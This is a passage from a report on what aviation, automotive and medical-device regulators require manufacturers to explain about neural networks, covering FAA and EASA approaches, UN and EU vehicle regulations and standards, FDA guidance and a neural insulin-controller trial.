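The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements, and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q. The issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. The FAA did not treat the fact that the network was only one component of the software as a reason to relax the assurance requirements.

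This list doesn't include explanations of individual outputs. Collins supplied a design rationale and a statement of limits, two of the six kinds of explanation from the first section, and backed them with tests. The final agreement may have required more than the white paper contained, but Ford's account also suggests that Collins did not have to explain individual outputs. He told the panel that Collins verifies a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether it is a neural network or conventional software.

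In Europe, the same function would probably count as Level 1B, so EASA would expect an explanation for the pilot, such as the fuel saved by climbing and the wind forecast used to estimate it.

The case is a limited precedent because DO-178C requires no structural coverage at DAL D. Collins therefore did not have to solve one of the main problems in certifying neural networks, and the agreement leaves open what could replace coverage at DAL C and above. An issue paper also settles only how a company may show compliance, and authorising particular equipment is a separate step.

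Bezzecchi and colleagues, writing in 2025, expected EASA to issue its first formal approvals of AI applications by the end of that year. Such approvals would show how much an applicant has to do in practice to meet explanation objectives such as EXP-12 and EXP-17.

### What the FAA wants to measure

The FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model in meetings with industry. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency expects applicants to write requirements for each system based on these characteristics and then show that the deployed system meets those requirements. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

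| Characteristic | What it covers | Example for a cruise altitude network |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data | The gap in feet between the network's altitude and the original algorithm's |
| Behaviour | What the model outputs inside and outside its ODD | The altitude it suggests for an aircraft heavier than the declared maximum |
| Expected error | The statistical error when the model is in use | The average error on flights it was not trained on |
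| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good an output is | The probability that a suggestion is within 1,000 feet of the best altitude |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | The effect of a slightly stronger headwind |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Whether the data include heavy aircraft in hot weather |

Sensitivity comes closest to an explanation. If a small change in the wind forecast changes the suggested altitude a lot and a small change in weight does not, an engineer learns something about what the output depends on, but only near the cases tested. The FAA treats sensitivity as a property to measure and keep within limits, and pilots need not see the result.

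The FAA uses "unintended behaviour" more narrowly than usual, to mean the model's output when an input is outside the ODD. If a network gave strange advice in a rare but valid situation, the FAA's scheme would treat it as an error, and an applicant might average it with thousands of ordinary cases, so that it barely affected the result. EASA's goal of showing the absence of unintended behaviours makes such a fault harder to overlook.

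### The draft joint standard

ED-324/ARP6983 is supposed to align the two authorities' approaches. If both recognise it, an applicant could follow one process for Europe and the United States, as applicants already do with DO-178C for ordinary software. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's web page for the working group responsible, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December.

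SAE International and EUROCAE told the FAA in August 2025 that the first issue would cover only models that engineers train offline by supervised learning (from examples with known correct answers) and that do not adapt afterwards. Applicants cannot use it for anything stricter than DAL C. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic management, but excludes information security and human factors.

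Excluding human factors leaves little room for explanations for pilots. EUROCAE plans a separate report on human factors, also due by the end of December, but it would assess concerns and not give applicants a process to follow.

Explanations for engineers and certifiers would fit within the standard's scope, and the committee writing it earlier listed explainability as a concern because designers and users may find a model's behaviour difficult to interpret or justify. In the August 2025 slides, however, the committee says the draft addresses safety through system requirements, data quality, a controlled development process and performance. The slides describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This is close to the FAA's position but not to EASA's, though the slides describe Draft 7, which the committee could still change.

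EASA's main worry is whether the standard will arrive in time to support its rulemaking, but the FAA thinks the standard concentrates too much on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model. The FAA could therefore accept the standard and still ask for evidence on its six characteristics, so publication might not end the need for issue papers in the United States.

### Reinforcement learning and flight-critical functions

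Suppose an engineer trains a flight controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator, then installs it with frozen weights. The FAA would class it as learned AI, so its roadmap allows for the controller. ED-324/ARP6983 excludes it because the training was not supervised. The committee has left reinforcement learning to a second issue, and EUROCAE does not expect even the gap analysis until June 2027. For now, the applicant would have to negotiate the means of compliance with the FAA from scratch.

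The six characteristics would also be awkward to apply. Precision compares outputs with expected outputs, but a controller trained by reinforcement learning has no list of correct outputs. The applicant could measure how well it flies in simulation, or use formal verification to check particular properties. Cofer (2023) describes such a check on a Boeing neural network for collision avoidance. The verification tool, Marabou, confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but found that it failed to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. In the same slides, Cofer asks how to improve the results of reinforcement learning. Finding a fault does not answer that question, but an explanation of the output might help an engineer decide what to change.

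A controller that keeps learning in flight is harder to certify. The FAA's 2026 list for small aeroplanes describes adaptive controllers and autopilots as "non-deterministic systems" and requires applicants to coordinate with the FAA, which is still drafting policy on them. A controller that no longer learns once in service is not in this category, regardless of how it was trained.

Criticality is a separate obstacle. A network with direct control of an airliner's flight path would probably fall under DAL A or B. EASA does not yet accept neural networks at those levels, and the standard's committee has not agreed on guidance for them. The FAA sets no fixed limit but wants to start with functions whose failure would have minor effects. In 2024, it estimated that harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. *Safety Assurance for Artificial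 Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report, still finds uncertainty about how to confidently certify applications such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance.

Manufacturers seem to be designing around these limits. At the panel that Evans describes, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi company Joby Aviation said that its autonomy system uses machine learning for only three functions (navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness) and classical methods for everything else.

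Small drones may be the exception, because the FAA accepts more risk where fewer people could be hurt. It suggests that DAL D may be appropriate on these aircraft even for a system whose failure could cause loss of control. A neural flight controller could therefore reach certification on a small drone first, with roughly the level of evidence that Collins needed for altitude advice.

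## What do car safety rules ask to have explained?

Car safety rules require manufacturers to explain a good deal to the authority, mainly the system's design and why they think it is safe. The rules contain nothing like EASA's nineteen explainability objectives, though a few clauses come close to requiring an explanation of why a network acts as it does. It is unclear what would satisfy these clauses when a single network turns camera images into a path, as Tesla's does.

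### The binding rules

Many countries base their car rules on UN Regulations, which the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) administers under a 1958 treaty. Countries that apply the same regulation recognise each other's approvals under it.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver control assistance systems, such as Tesla's, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises and remains responsible. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on a motorway and the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over. Both change often, and the Council of the EU listed amendments to each for a possible vote in June 2026.

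The EU has a separate law for vehicles that need no driver, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It applies to vehicles that drive themselves within a set area, along a fixed route or in a car park. So far it has mostly been used for small fleets, because the exemptions these vehicles need are limited to 1,500 registrations of each type a year. An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), began to lift that limit in March 2026, starting with automated valet parking.

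On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum voted for a UN regulation covering automated driving systems of every kind. The regulation is not yet law, though headlines such as The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) described it as adopted. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the draft, numbered 185, on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it takes effect after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

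The forum also approved a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a separate 1998 treaty whose members include the United States. The regulation takes effect in a country only after that country writes it into its own law.

### What manufacturers explain to the authority

Regulation 171 and the EU regulation have similar documentation requirements. The manufacturer must explain what the system does, how it controls the car and what its safety concept is. The safety concept describes the measures that keep risk reasonable, both when a part fails and when everything works as designed. The authority then checks that the explanation is understandable and logical, and tests whether the car behaves as described.

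Both regulations require the manufacturer to list every input and sensed variable and describe how each one affects the system's behaviour. This is easy for a wheel-speed sensor in a conventional braking system. For an end-to-end driving network, the difficulty depends on what counts as a variable. If the whole front camera counts as one variable, a sentence about the view of the road ahead might be enough, though it would explain almost nothing about the network. If each pixel is a variable, nobody could write the description. The same annexes require a piping diagram for any hydraulic equipment, which suggests that their drafters had more traditional machinery in mind.

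The manufacturer also has to show how it "determined the realisation of the system logic" during development. For a neural network, this would presumably mean describing the training data and training objective and explaining why it chose them.

The EU regulation goes further in one respect, requiring the manufacturer's safety analysis to cover the decision-making process behind the car's driving, including emergency manoeuvres. This is the closest either text comes to requiring an account of the model itself. However, the European Commission doesn't specify how detailed the account should be, and the authority assesses the safety argument through spot checks. The manufacturer keeps the analysis confidential. The authority may inspect it at the company's engineering offices, but an accident victim or a rival engineer would not normally see it.

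The wording of Regulation 171 creates a further difficulty for neural networks. A system that "shall" do something must always do it, while one that "shall aim to" do it may occasionally fail. If the system "shall be designed to" do it, UNECE accepts that tests cannot establish compliance and expects the authority to examine the design, for instance the control strategies. But the control strategy of an end-to-end network is in its weights, so the authority learns little from examining the design. An explanation of the network would therefore be most valuable for the clauses that UNECE considered too hard to test.

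If the car fails one of the two softer kinds of requirement during the assessment, the manufacturer has to show why it failed and why the risk is still reasonable. This means explaining the car's behaviour, but only for failures that occur during the assessment, and a rare fault may well not occur then.

The EU regulation is stricter about simulators than about driving networks. A manufacturer that relies on simulation must identify the parameters that most affect the simulator's output, for example by changing them slightly and measuring the effect. If the simulation has random elements, the manufacturer must be able to repeat a run exactly. Engineers could do both with a frozen driving network, and the results would help explain it, but the regulation doesn't require either.

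### What the driver sees

Under Regulation 171, the system has to tell the driver:

- whether it is active or on stand-by
- when it is carrying out or planning a manoeuvre
- when it reaches, or is about to reach, the limits of what it can handle
- when it has failed
- when the driver needs to do something

These messages should also encourage the driver to understand what the system intends to do. EASA asks for more in EXP-12, under which the user should be able to judge whether a decision is appropriate.

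Under UNECE rules, a system that asks the driver to confirm a lane change may propose one only for a "justifiable reason", and must not start the change if that reason no longer applies. The system must display the proposal but doesn't have to display the reason. A conventional system might store the reason as a variable, such as "slow lorry ahead". An end-to-end network may have no such variable, in which case its developers would have to add one or find another way to show that the reason exists.

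Regulation 171 doesn't require a car to announce ordinary braking in its lane as a manoeuvre. It defines a manoeuvre as a change of path that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel, and braking in lane doesn't change the car's path.

The manufacturer must also provide free material that explains the system's capabilities, limits and messages in non-technical language. It must not mislead customers about the level of automation. The material describes what drivers can expect in general, but it cannot help them understand why the system did something unexpected on a particular occasion.

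The European Commission's regulation requires a driverless vehicle to give passengers the information they need for safety and to signal when it intends to pull over and stop because it can't continue. If the manufacturer's safety concept includes a remote operator, the operator must have a view of the inside of the vehicle and its surroundings. The Commission evidently expects the operator to assess the situation from this view, since the regulation doesn't require the vehicle to explain its choices.

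### Records and reports

The EU regulation lists seventeen events that a driverless vehicle must record, including collisions, failures and the start of an emergency operation. Each entry contains the event type, date, time, position and software version. It also contains the "reason for the occurrence, as appropriate", which looks like a requirement to log explanations.

This field is likely to hold something short, such as "collision risk". A network that outputs only a path doesn't produce such a label, so the manufacturer would have to add software that assigns one. That software could be wrong about why the network braked, and the regulation has no separate test of whether the recorded reason is true. EASA leaves the same gap in EXP-17, its objective on the validity of explanations.

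The required entries also don't include camera images, which an investigator would need to rerun the network. Unless the manufacturer has chosen to save those images, the log would show when and where an event happened but lack the material needed to explain it.

Regulation 157 requires a similar recorder, also with a field for the reason. It treats any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, so the system records hard braking even if there was no obstacle. The original version of Regulation 171 requires a monitoring programme but doesn't list events for a recorder to capture.

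Both Regulation 171 and the EU regulation require reports to the authority once cars are in use. Under Regulation 171, the manufacturer reports any collision it learns of in which someone needs medical help or an airbag inflates, if the system was on at the time or within the previous five seconds. It then investigates whether the system was involved and reports its findings. The yearly report is mostly totals, such as distance driven and the number of times the system switched itself off.

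The EU regulation requires immediate notice of serious collisions and a report within a month on certain other problems, including newly discovered safety issues that the manufacturer has had to fix. The report must describe any traffic scenario that the manufacturer had not anticipated. This may be the most useful explanation the regulation requires, because the authority learns from it which situations cause the problem, not just that one car had it.

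### The coming UN regulation and the safety case

Draft Regulation 185 relies heavily on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The co-chair of the drafting group explained at a March meeting that the drafts depend more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to minutes reproduced in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) describes the same approach in the parallel global regulation, which also requires a data storage system.

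This approach suits neural networks in some ways, because fixed tests cover only the situations that the regulators thought of. But it leaves open how much explanation the manufacturer has to provide. One company might argue from millions of test miles and say little about the network. Another might use explanations to show that its network responds to pedestrians themselves and not to the crossings where they usually appear. An authority could accept either argument, or decide that the first is incomplete because it doesn't account for some strange behaviour in testing.

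Guidance may narrow this freedom. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a draft from May, explains, with examples, how to meet the requirements, including those for the safety case, but adds no obligations. UNECE's working party was considering a revised version in September.

### Voluntary standards

Three voluntary standards help manufacturers build the argument that regulators want to see. They extend or complement ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions.

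ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. A car that brakes for a shadow may have working sensors, a working computer and software that runs as written. Engineers using the standard look for "triggering conditions", the features of a situation that set off the unwanted behaviour. They try to find unknown hazardous situations and reduce the risk from known ones. A triggering condition explains what in the outside world led to the behaviour, but not what happened inside the network. Engineers can often find one by testing alone.

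ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), extends both earlier standards to AI. It is a "publicly available specification", which is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full international standard, and ISO already lists it for revision. According to its introduction, AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on what makes an AI system safe enough. The specification therefore focuses on helping each project build its own assurance argument.

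No heading in ISO/PAS 8800 mentions explainability. It would fit most obviously in Annex D, which discusses safety-related properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to support a claim of safety, or in Annex G, which discusses design and development measures. Both annexes are "informative", which in ISO's terminology means that they contain no requirements. A manufacturer could present explainability as a property of its network, or list saliency maps among its measures, but it could also conform to the specification without doing either. The introduction's examples of further reading on safety-related properties are reports on bias and on the robustness of neural networks.

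ISO proposes a causal model of how weaknesses in an AI system arise and lead to errors, which is different from an explanation of a particular output. For example, a team might trace needless braking to a shortage of training images taken near bridges. This would help the team prevent the fault, even if nobody could identify which part of an image made the car brake.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers safety cases for vehicles that operate without human supervision. It gives manufacturers long lists of hazards and pitfalls to address, but doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a technology. Its main use here is to expose gaps in an argument. If a manufacturer claims that its network brakes only when necessary, an assessor can ask for evidence, which could include explanations and test results.

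### Accounts after the fact in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own cars, so no authority reviews a driving network before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards if it suspects a safety defect, and can order a recall. In its information requests, NHTSA typically asks for the manufacturer's own assessment of the cause and the failure mechanism. These requests call for a causal explanation more directly than most of the European clauses do, but manufacturers receive them only after a problem has come to light.

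NHTSA opened an investigation of this type in February 2022 after receiving 354 complaints about Tesla cars braking unexpectedly. Many drivers reported that their cars slowed sharply and repeatedly while driver assistance was on. The manufacturer also needs to find the cause for its own sake, because a recall that fixes the wrong thing leaves the defect in place.

NHTSA has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, under a standing order first issued in 2021. These reports cover the crash and whether the system was engaged. They help NHTSA decide what to investigate, but a company can complete one without knowing why its network acted as it did.

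The American approach may move closer to the UN's. NHTSA asked for public comment on the draft global rules in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). An outline NHTSA (2026) submitted to the UN drafting group in October lists the safety case and data reporting among its possible chapters.

### A car that brakes for no visible reason

Suppose a car with an end-to-end driving network is travelling at 110 km/h on a clear, dry motorway. As it approaches a bridge, it brakes to 70 km/h over three seconds for no reason that anyone in the car can see, then speeds up again. The deceleration is about 3.7 m/s², which is uncomfortable but gentler than an emergency stop.

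The table shows what each rule would require the manufacturer to produce if it applied to the network. The last column covers a crash in which the car behind hits the vehicle and someone needs medical help.

| Rule | Before the car goes on sale | After the braking, without a crash | After an injury crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | How each input affects behaviour, and an explanation if the fault appears during assessment | Nothing about this event | Prompt notice, then findings on whether the system was involved |
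| UN Regulation 157 | A similar description of the system and its safety concept | No emergency record, because the braking is below 5 m/s² | A record of the collision and a report to the authority |
| EU 2022/1426 | The same, plus an analysis of decision-making | A log entry with a reason, if the system began an emergency operation | Immediate notice and a log entry |
| UN Regulation 185 (not in force) | A safety case | Monitoring of performance in service | Reporting under the same monitoring scheme |
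| ISO 21448 (voluntary) | An analysis of conditions that could trigger needless braking | A check on whether bridges are a new triggering condition | The same check, with more urgency |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (voluntary) | An assurance argument for the AI components | A fresh look at the argument in the light of field data | The same |
| UL 4600 (voluntary, driverless only) | A safety case that deals with unnecessary braking | An update if the event undermines the case | The same |
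| US federal rules | The manufacturer's own certification | An account of the cause, if NHTSA investigates | A crash report if the case meets NHTSA's criteria, and possibly an investigation |

None of the binding rules would automatically require the manufacturer to find out that the network had reacted to the bridge's shadow. If nobody is hurt, the event might not appear in a report. Under the American process, regulators could ask for the cause, but probably only after many drivers had complained.

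Engineers who look into the event could rerun the network on the saved images with the shadow lightened and see whether the car would still brake. If it wouldn't, the output depended on the shadow. They would still need to know which other shadows have the same effect, and at what times of day and speeds. To judge the fix, an authority would need that answer for a whole region of possible images.

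### Driving models that state their reasons

Some recent driving models seem to offer a simpler solution because they output a reason for what they do. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, from late 2025, produces a short causal explanation along with the path, such as "slowing down because a cyclist is ahead". Nvidia has promoted its Alpamayo models partly on their ability to explain driving decisions.

Neither Regulation 171 nor the EU regulation gives such text special status. A manufacturer could include it in the analysis of decision-making, display it to tell the driver what the car is about to do, or store it as the "reason for the occurrence". In each case, the authority would need to know whether the text describes what actually produced the car's path.

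Alpamayo-R1's developers ran a weaker test of whether the text and the path agree. They converted each path into a simple description, such as slowing down or turning left, and compared it with the action in the text. Rewarding the model for agreement during training improved consistency by 37%. This is worthwhile because a car that announces a left turn and goes right is unsafe. But the test doesn't check the stated reason. "Slowing for the cyclist" agrees with braking even if the network braked for a shadow and would have braked on an empty road.

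In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), Song and colleagues tested whether driving models that reason in words before planning a path use that reasoning to choose the path. Removing the written reasoning hardly changed how well the models planned, while removing information about the car's own motion and route made their planning much worse. The researchers suggest that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does little to determine the path. They trained these models themselves, so reasoning might have more effect in a commercial system, but its manufacturer would have to show that.

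If a model's explanation says it braked for a cyclist, an engineer can check this by editing the cyclist out of the images and running the model again. If the model still brakes, the cyclist was not necessary for the braking, however reasonable the explanation sounded. If it no longer brakes, the result supports the explanation, but only for that scene.

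## What do medical device rules ask to have explained?

Medical device regulators ask manufacturers in detail how they built and tested a neural network and what they tell its users, but rarely ask why the network produced a particular output. In the United States, advisory software can fall outside device regulation entirely if its recommendations are explained well enough. A controller that doses patients by itself does not qualify, however well its maker can explain it.

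### What the FDA asks manufacturers to disclose

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medium- and high-risk devices before they go on sale. Its most detailed text on neural networks is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which it issued as draft guidance that January. The FDA gave the final version second-tier priority for fiscal 2026. On 2 October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it had become a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027.

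Even the final version will not be binding. The FDA says that "should" in its guidance means recommended but not required. Reviewers can still ask for more information before they authorise a device, so a manufacturer that omits a recommended item may well have to supply it later.

| Audience | What the FDA recommends disclosing |
|---|---|
| FDA reviewers | The model's architecture, inputs, parameters and training procedure, its data, the test results, the user interface, and the risk that users will misunderstand it |
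| Users | That the device uses AI and how, how far it automates the task, what its outputs mean, what happens if an input is lost, how well it works for different groups of patients, and its known limitations |
| The public | The type of model, its limitations, the size and source of the data sets, the statistical confidence of its predictions, and any plans for updates, but no trade secrets |

The description for reviewers should be detailed enough for a "competent AI practitioner" to produce an equivalent model. This standard is unusually concrete, but someone who reproduced the network from the description would find the new one as hard to understand as the original.

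The FDA calls the model "part of the mechanism of action" of the device, so it wants a clear explanation of the data used to develop it. One of its examples is a set of skin photographs in which a ruler appears beside the melanomas. A network trained on these photographs may learn to detect rulers, and it will still look accurate if the test photographs have the same flaw.

The FDA's main remedy is better testing. It recommends that test data generally come from different clinics than the training data, that developers have no access to the test data, and that manufacturers report results for each important subgroup of patients. Such testing can expose the ruler problem without anyone explaining the network, because accuracy will drop at a clinic that doesn't use rulers. But it works only if the pattern is absent from at least one test site, and the developers may not know which patterns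 to test for.

The FDA discusses explanations of outputs in a single paragraph of an appendix. It says that explainability tools can make a model more transparent and increase users' confidence in its outputs, but that poorly designed ones could "significantly mislead users", so it recommends that manufacturers validate these tools through appropriate testing. This goes a little further than EASA's EXP-17, which has no suggested means of compliance, but the FDA doesn't specify the test. For example, a study could show that doctors understand a heatmap without showing that the heatmap describes the network accurately.

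The same appendix states that suitable transparency information has been shown to more than double people's willingness to use a device. Greater willingness is a doubtful reason to recommend an explanation, since a misleading one could increase it too. The FDA is more cautious about safety, and warns that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it.

### Transparency principles and plans for later changes

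The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator published joint transparency principles for machine learning devices in June 2024. The principles have no legal force and cover communication with everyone a device affects, including patients who never operate it. The regulators want manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance and, "when available", its logic, meaning how it reached an output. Because of that qualifier, a manufacturer that cannot describe the logic can still follow the principles.

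A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission if it retrains a network in a way that could significantly affect safety. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to authorise planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's current recommendations for these plans are in its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

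In the plan, the manufacturer describes each intended change, how it will develop and test the change, and what benefits and risks it expects. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still require a new submission. The recommendations are not binding, but an authorised plan has legal effect because the manufacturer can skip a new submission only for changes that follow it.

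For an insulin controller, the plan might allow yearly retraining on new users' data, provided that the new version causes no more low blood sugar than the old one in a fixed set of simulated patients. The FDA would then know in advance what could change and how the manufacturer would check it. It might still not know why the retrained network gave a larger dose than the old one in the same situation.

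### When an explanation takes software out of device law

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. The software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information.
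3. Its purpose is to support a health professional, or give them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

Under the fourth criterion, the quality of an explanation can determine whether the FDA regulates the software. The agency interprets the criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is final guidance but, like the FDA's other guidance, not binding. The FDA issued the current version on 29 January 2026, replacing one issued three weeks earlier.

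The law firm Frier Levitt says that to meet the fourth criterion, the software or its labelling should identify the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. According to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, the software should also show the patient details relevant to its recommendation and note any that are unknown. A doctor could then work through the case and reach a different conclusion. This kind of explanation is more practical than a saliency map because the doctor can check the recommendation against medical knowledge without needing to know what happened inside the software.

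The 2026 revision relaxed one part of the FDA's approach. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the agency will not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. In a radiology example from DLA Piper (2026), software may summarise a radiologist's own findings and suggest a diagnosis from clinical guidelines for the radiologist to revise, but software that analyses the image itself remains a device. Software also remains a device if its output depends on inputs that nobody can verify from well-understood sources.

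The FDA also changed how it treats software for time-critical decisions. It used to exclude such software under the third criterion, but now reasons under the fourth that a professional in a hurry may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach is unchanged and that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". But the new reasoning is better, because an explanation that nobody has time to read gives no protection. For the same reason, EASA sees no benefit in real-time explanations during an emergency.

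Under the exemption, software is not a device if its explanations are good enough, so the FDA does not review it before sale. No authority then tests whether the explanations are accurate. A plausible but false explanation of a recommendation could therefore both satisfy the doctor and exempt the software from the review that might have found the fault.

A closed-loop insulin controller would still be a device even if the manufacturer attached a perfect explanation to every dose. It analyses a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor, which the FDA treats as a pattern, unlike a single laboratory result. It also commands a pump instead of making recommendations to a health professional, so nobody reviews a dose before the pump delivers it. According to the National Law Review, the FDA now considers the level of automation when it applies the fourth criterion for exempting software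 from the device definition. Changing the network into an adviser for doctors wouldn't be enough to exempt it, because it would still analyse the stream of glucose readings.

### Rules for controllers that act on the body

The FDA's legally binding requirements for insulin controllers come from special controls, which are rules for a particular type of medium-risk device. The agency often writes them when it authorises the first device of a type and adds them to the federal regulations later, sometimes years later. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists two types of software, including one that analyses images from a swallowed camera, whose special controls entered the regulations nearly three years after the FDA first classified the software.

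The special controls for interoperable automated glycaemic controllers, in 21 CFR 862.1356, date from the authorisation of Control-IQ in December 2019. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) explains that Control-IQ, which Tandem Diabetes Care sells, grew out of research at the university. The manufacturer of such a controller must provide:

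- clinical data that represent the intended users and realistic situations
- a study showing that users can operate it safely
- evidence that treatment stays safe when the connection to the sensor or pump fails
- an analysis that traces every hazard to a control and shows that each control works in the final design
- a stored record of commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections
- training for users and health professionals, and labelling that reports clinical performance and safety

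The hazard analysis partly restores the traceability that a neural network lacks. For example, an engineer can trace the hazard "too much insulin overnight" to a dose limit outside the network and test that limit. The special controls don't require an explanation of any individual dose. The record shows what the controller commanded, but an investigator would also need the glucose readings and the controller's internal state to work out why it gave those commands.

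For closed-loop devices in general, the FDA's 2023 guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*, gives non-binding recommendations on matters such as sensor faults, testing with simulated patients, and a fallback mode for when the controller cannot continue safely. The FDA also warns designers that people may become less attentive and lose skills when a machine takes over a task. It mostly wants users to have information about the state of the system, such as its current mode and whether the sensor is working.

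IEC 60601-1-10, a voluntary international standard, covers the development of these controllers. It uses control engineering terms for how far a patient's measurements overshoot the target, how long they take to settle, and how far they remain from the target afterwards. An engineer can measure these without looking inside the controller, so they apply to a neural network as easily as to a conventional algorithm. The results show how the controller behaves in the conditions tested, but not why.

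### What European law requires

The EU's Medical Device Regulation is binding but does not require models to be explainable. Under the general safety and performance requirements in Annex I, software must be repeatable and reliable and perform as intended, and its developers must follow the state of the art in development, risk management, verification and validation. A frozen network can easily meet the repeatability requirement.

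Annex I also requires manufacturers to deal with risks by first making the design safer, then adding protective measures such as alarms, and only then relying on warnings and training. This order limits how far a safety argument can rely on explanations to the user. For example, a manufacturer cannot leave out a dose limit that would prevent an overdose and instead tell the wearer why overdoses occur.

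A device that delivers a substance must do so accurately enough to be safe, and must be able to prevent or indicate a dangerous error in the amount. The instructions for use must cover the intended patients and users, the expected clinical benefits, the device's performance and the remaining risks. Laypeople who will use the device must be able to understand and apply this information. Like the labelling under American rules, the instructions describe the product in general, not the reasons for individual doses.

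Annex II comes closer to requiring manufacturers to explain the model. The technical documentation must include the device's principles of operation and its mode of action, "scientifically demonstrated if necessary". For a conventional insulin controller, this could be a set of equations relating insulin to blood sugar. For a neural network, the manufacturer could describe the training and cite clinical results, or could try to show what the network's doses depend on. The Regulation does not specify which of these is sufficient.

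The European classification rules are stricter than the American ones. A treatment device whose built-in diagnostic function largely determines the patient's treatment, such as a closed-loop system, is in class III, the highest-risk class under the Regulation. The manufacturer must normally carry out a clinical investigation and write a summary of safety and clinical performance for the public. The evidence is reviewed by a notified body, an independent organisation that national authorities designate to assess devices. A controller that counts as medium-risk in the United States can therefore need the most demanding assessment in Europe, where the additional requirements are mainly for clinical evidence.

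MDCG 2025-6 (June 2025) gives non-binding answers about how the Regulation fits with the EU AI Act. The Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents national authorities, produced it with the EU's AI Board. It groups explainability with transparency and human oversight, as a way to help people interpret outputs and use the device properly. These duties come mainly from the AI Act, and whether that Act applies directly to devices is a separate question. The guidance doesn't prescribe a method of explanation or a way to prove that the explanation is accurate.

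### The neural-network artificial pancreas

Researchers at the University of Virginia have tested a neural insulin controller on people without explaining its doses. They trained the network to reproduce a conventional algorithm's doses with less computation. The conventional algorithm uses model predictive control, which forecasts the wearer's blood sugar and chooses a dose to keep it near the target. It relies on a differential-equation model of metabolism in diabetes, according to BiotechHunter's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, a copy of the trial's registration.

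Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes took part in a randomised crossover trial in 2023, meaning that each used both controllers, in random order. They stayed at a hotel and used each one for 20 hours while keeping to their daily routines as closely as possible. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a review, gives the results:

| | Neural network | Conventional algorithm |
|---|---|---|
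| Time in target range (70 to 180 mg/dL) | 86.1% | 87.5% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Computation | One-sixth | Full |

Over 20 hours, the difference in time in range was about 17 minutes, and the difference in time below range was about one minute. This is good evidence that, for these adults in this setting, the network was an adequate substitute. It is weak evidence about rare events, because the fifteen participants used the network for only 300 hours in total. The University of Virginia stated that the system needed more research before patients could use it.

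The follow-up trial tested AIDANET, the miniature version, in ordinary life. Its six participants also spent a week on their usual treatment for comparison. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* reports an average time in range of 66.4% with AIDANET and 63.3% with usual care. Time below range was 1.6% with AIDANET and 0.9% with usual care, or roughly 23 and 13 minutes a day. There were no serious adverse events, but six people for seven days is only 42 person-days. Even if AIDANET caused a serious event once every 14 person-days on average, a trial of this size would have about a 5% chance of having none.

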